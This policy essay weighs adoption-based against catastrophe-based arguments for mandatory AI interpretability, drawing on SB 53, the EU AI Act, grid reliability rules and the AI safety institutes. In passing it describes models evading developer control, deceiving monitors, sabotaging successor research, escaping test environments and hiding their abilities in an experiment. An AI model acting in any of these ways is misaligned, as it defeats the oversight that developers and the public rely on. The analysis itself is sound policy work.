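If courts could make the company pay for all the damage, it would have to count harm to others as well as its own losses. But liability works poorly for catastrophes. The damage may exceed everything the company owns, victims may be unable to prove which model was responsible, and no one would be alive to sue after human extinction.

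Suppose a law requires the audit, and the resulting delay costs customers another $30 million, bringing the total cost to $40 million. A legislator who considers only buyers and sellers would count $1 million of benefit, but one who considers everyone would count $50 million and vote for the law.

The first premise of the objection has exceptions. Governments also protect buyers who can't judge what they are buying. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to prove that a new medicine is effective as well as safe. A business may also need protection from its rivals' mistakes. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because a second accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

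An advocate could say the same about AI. One company's disaster might frighten customers away from every company's products, and the careless company would bear only part of the lost sales. This is probably the adoption argument's best case for a binding rule. But it counts only the sales that AI companies lose as the harm of a disaster, so it justifies only as much caution as protects those sales, which would be very little if customers forgave the industry quickly.

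### Rules made in the name of reliability

Two precedents suggest that the objection is too strong. The first is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Lawmakers wrote both kinds of reason into its first article. They wanted to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act is binding, and a company that engages in a practice it forbids can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which, according to the Act's preamble, include losing control of a model.

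However, the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and its main power here was to harmonise the single market. Any EU law on AI would have had to cite the market as a reason, whatever its supporters cared about. The market explains why Europe should have one set of rules instead of twenty-seven, but not why a company that sells hiring software should have to check it for discrimination. The Act's heaviest duties apply to uses that could hurt people, and the protective half of its first article justifies those duties.

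European officials have since used the other half to argue for delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, as part of a package meant to cut paperwork and help European companies compete. This is roughly what the objection predicts. But the Commission did not propose postponing the duties on systemic risk, so a law with two justifications may keep the provisions most directly about safety when officials relax the others.

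Electricity is the better precedent because Congress made rules for it in the name of reliability. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility had failed to trim, while a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. At the time, utilities followed reliability standards voluntarily, under an industry council they had set up in 1968. In 2005 Congress allowed federal regulators to make reliability standards compulsory. The compulsory standards took effect in 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

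But Congress defined reliable operation as running the grid so that a sudden disturbance doesn't cause instability or cascading failures, which is not the kind of reliability that matters to a chatbot's customers. New Yorkers who had never bought anything from the Ohio utility had lost power because of it, which makes the blackout a textbook externality. Congress also withheld the power to set standards for "adequacy", meaning whether a utility has enough generating capacity to serve its customers. States already regulated adequacy, but the division fits the first premise well because the new federal rules covered the failures that spread.

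An advocate could use "reliability" in this sense and ask for interpretability because one company's failure can spread to people who never chose to rely on it. This reliability argument could later support a binding rule, but it is already close to the risk argument.

The timing is less encouraging, because Congress did not pass compulsory standards until two years after the blackout, although an expert panel advising the Department of Energy had recommended them in 1998. Experts had made the same argument for years, and it became persuasive once 50 million people had lost power. AI safety advocates can hope for a warning of that size, but they can't plan on surviving the catastrophe they want to prevent.

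### The climate bill that promised jobs and security

Campaigners for the American climate bill of 2009–10 tried to win support for a costly rule by promoting its side benefits. The bill would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it 219 to 212 in June 2009, but in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on passing any version.

Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, attributes part of the bill's failure to framing. Consultants urged environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health and foreign oil, and to avoid global warming itself. During the Senate debate, one campaign spent about $50 million on advertisements with the message "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the money was largely wasted because the advertisements didn't explain how the bill would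 help viewers' own families and rarely dramatised the threat. Opponents were much more concrete, calling the bill "cap and tax" and claiming that it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

This supports the critics, because a dispute over mandatory interpretability tests could easily go the same way. A company could tell legislators how many weeks a test would delay its next model, while the advocate could only reply that customers would trust AI more in the long run.

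But Skocpol puts most of the blame on organisation. The main coalition behind the bill, the US Climate Action Partnership, brought more than two dozen company chiefs together with the heads of large environmental groups. They spent years negotiating a detailed blueprint in private and expected the companies to bring Republican votes. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) summarises her view that they concentrated on making deals in Congress when they should have energised their own supporters. They also failed to notice how far the Republican Party had moved against them. In the end no Republican senator supported any version of cap and trade.

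She compares this with the campaign for health reform, which succeeded in March 2010. A coalition of unions and community groups spent $47 million over two years, less than climate campaigners had available, and put much of it into a network that reached dozens of states. When the health bill nearly failed in early 2010, local members of the network pressed wavering Democrats to pass it, while the climate campaigners had nobody who could do the same for their bill.

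Skocpol's remedy combines a national movement with benefits that ordinary people can see. She was interested in a rival proposal that would have charged companies for permits and paid most of the proceeds to citizens, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. She doubted that even severe weather would put global warming at the top of the national agenda. Her report's title comes from an environmental leader who said, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it", but the problem she most wants to name is the strength of the political opposition. Citing her as evidence that plain talk of catastrophe wins votes would be a misreading.

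One of her observations about coalitions applies closely to AI. The companies in the climate partnership could bargain for a bill that suited them while belonging to business associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups relied entirely on the partnership, so they kept making concessions. Similarly, an AI company can join safety advocates in asking for interpretability funding while paying a trade association to oppose compulsory tests. Advocates who have presented the company as a natural ally would then have to explain to officials why it can't be trusted to test voluntarily.

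### Laws written about catastrophe

California legislators have written catastrophic risk into law as a reason for AI safety rules. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). He had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls SB 53 the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models.

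The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of customers wrong answers doesn't meet this definition.

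Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

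This last duty would be very hard to justify with the adoption argument, because a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories has no customers whose trust it could lose. The model could still escape its developer's control or secretly sabotage research on its successors, so the legislators' reason applies.

Yet citing catastrophic risk as the justification did not produce a strong law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version explained that the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans. It required developers only to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

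SB 53 also has a gap that matters for interpretability. Its most urgent reporting duty covers critical safety incidents, which include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Advocates who argue for interpretability on grounds of risk most hope that it will reveal a hidden goal in a model's activations before the model acts on it, but a developer that found one would apparently not have to report an incident.

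Besides warning of catastrophe, the legislators wrote in their findings that transparency can advance competition and public trust, and they praised AI's potential for medicine and the Californian economy. These points may have made the bill easier to support, but the legislators still defined its duties in terms of mass death and loss of control.

#### Disclosure and purchasing

SB 53 closely resembles the disclosure rule Amodei had asked for, though his would also have covered how companies use interpretability to test models before release. He mentions that Anthropic had suggested disclosure as an approach for California. Amodei cited both risk and adoption, while the legislators focused on catastrophe, yet both chose disclosure. The strength of a rule evidently depends on more than the reason for it.

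The Federation of American Scientists memo treats the government as a customer, so it doesn't need to show an external harm. Like any buyer, an agency can favour a product it understands without proving that opaque AI endangers anyone else. This makes the proposal easier to defend but limits what it can do. A company can ignore the preference by not selling to the agency, and the preference doesn't apply to models the company keeps for itself, which SB 53 does cover.

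#### The proposed ban

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a far more demanding bill, which they justified by the risk of catastrophe. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, it would outlaw any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

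The adoption argument can't be used to defend this bill, because the bill's purpose is to keep certain products from existing. But the bill would still create a lot of work for interpretability researchers. The new agency would look for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and supervise their removal. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits such as the capacity to deceive humans. An inspector who had to certify that a model lacked such a trait would want more evidence than its good behaviour.

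Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The day before the bill appeared, President Trump described AI as a race and said, "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Officials concerned with competitiveness can therefore cite it as a direct argument against a ban, and advocates who have spent years agreeing that America must win will find it awkward to object.

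#### What may happen next

California may soon go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown or to cap AI's use in designing its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links these recommendations to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Nick Maduros, whose agency prepared the report, said safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin." Evidently an official can use the language of adoption while proposing emergency shutdown powers. But a cap on self-improvement would deliberately slow innovation, and the state justifies it by the danger of catastrophe.

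For now these are only recommendations. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. One recent law creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and another will make AI auditors register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53 (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Congress could override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one attempt in the House. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would also replace state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,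 2026). If the final law included that power, advocates would need to persuade a federal official to delay a particular model, perhaps one that customers were eager to buy, and an argument about the benefits of adoption would be of little use.

### Two institutes that dropped the word "safety"

The objection also assumes that officials who first supported interpretability to promote adoption will keep thinking of it that way. But Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in late 2023, and both removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

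Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech. Its researchers kept studying models that might escape human control. In July the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with partners in several countries. Later that year its researchers published an experiment in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and a second team mostly failed to identify those models. Supporters of the risk argument worry about this same problem.

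The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The center's staff kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. They also began comparing Chinese models with American ones, and reported in September that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than those built on American models. The center's current remit doesn't mention losing control of an American system.

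The two institutes changed their names in similar ways but then did rather different work. The ministers in charge, the staff who stayed and the money available probably mattered more than the label. Two cases can't settle this, particularly since the two governments disagreed about much else. But both institutes began with "safety" in their names and lost it in less than two years, so an advocate who insists on the right framing at the start may gain very little.

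The electricity industry offers a more hopeful example for people who begin with adoption. Utilities founded a council in 1968 to help them run a dependable grid, and for decades it could not punish anyone. After the new law, federal regulators chose the same council to write and enforce the compulsory standards. It already had engineers and draft rules, and its industry origins did not disqualify it.

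Framing probably lasts longer when legislators write it into a statute. Neither AI institute depended on a law that defined its purpose, so ministers could redirect it by announcement. A governor who wanted SB 53 to cover economic competitiveness instead of catastrophe would need the legislature to amend it. Advocates should therefore worry more about any definition of success in the law that creates a research programme than about the speeches that accompany the programme.

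### What adoption money can do for a later rule

Supporters of the adoption argument have a good reply to the objection. Legislators need a workable test as well as a reason, because they can't require one that nobody knows how to perform. Amodei opposed compulsory interpretability tests in 2025 partly because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. If research funded to make AI dependable produces a test that works, that difficulty disappears, whatever the officials who funded it intended.

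Interpretability research might also supply the missing evidence of danger. Amodei argues that the opacity of models makes it hard to find definitive proof that they deceive people or seek power, and so hard to rally support for addressing the problem. An engineer tracing an ordinary fault could find such proof by accident. A legislature that saw it could then justify a rule by the risk of catastrophe, even if no advocate had ever mentioned that risk.

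*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later legislators can use. *Trust but Verify* argues that California will also need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Engineers trained on projects meant to speed up adoption could do that work, and the tools that AI Forge's teams are supposed to release openly could help them.

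The reply is weaker where a company owns the tools. Its engineers may find something alarming while fixing a product, and the company has a commercial reason to correct it quietly. Under SB 53 it might not have to tell anyone. A legislature may therefore need a disclosure rule to get that evidence, and an advocate has to justify that rule before seeing the evidence.

The reply also fails if the research has shifted to debugging products. Legislators could then learn that interpretability is practical and still not know whether it detects deceptive models.

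But legislators will need measurements even if they fully accept the risk argument. In the earlier example, a compulsory audit cost $40 million and was worth $50 million because it lowered the chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points. If the true reduction is only 0.01 points, the audit is worth $10 million, and a legislator who cares about everyone should vote against it. Nobody can yet say which figure is closer for any real audit. Advocates who warned of catastrophe from the beginning would still have to measure the reduction, and they might rely on tools that someone else had funded to promote adoption.
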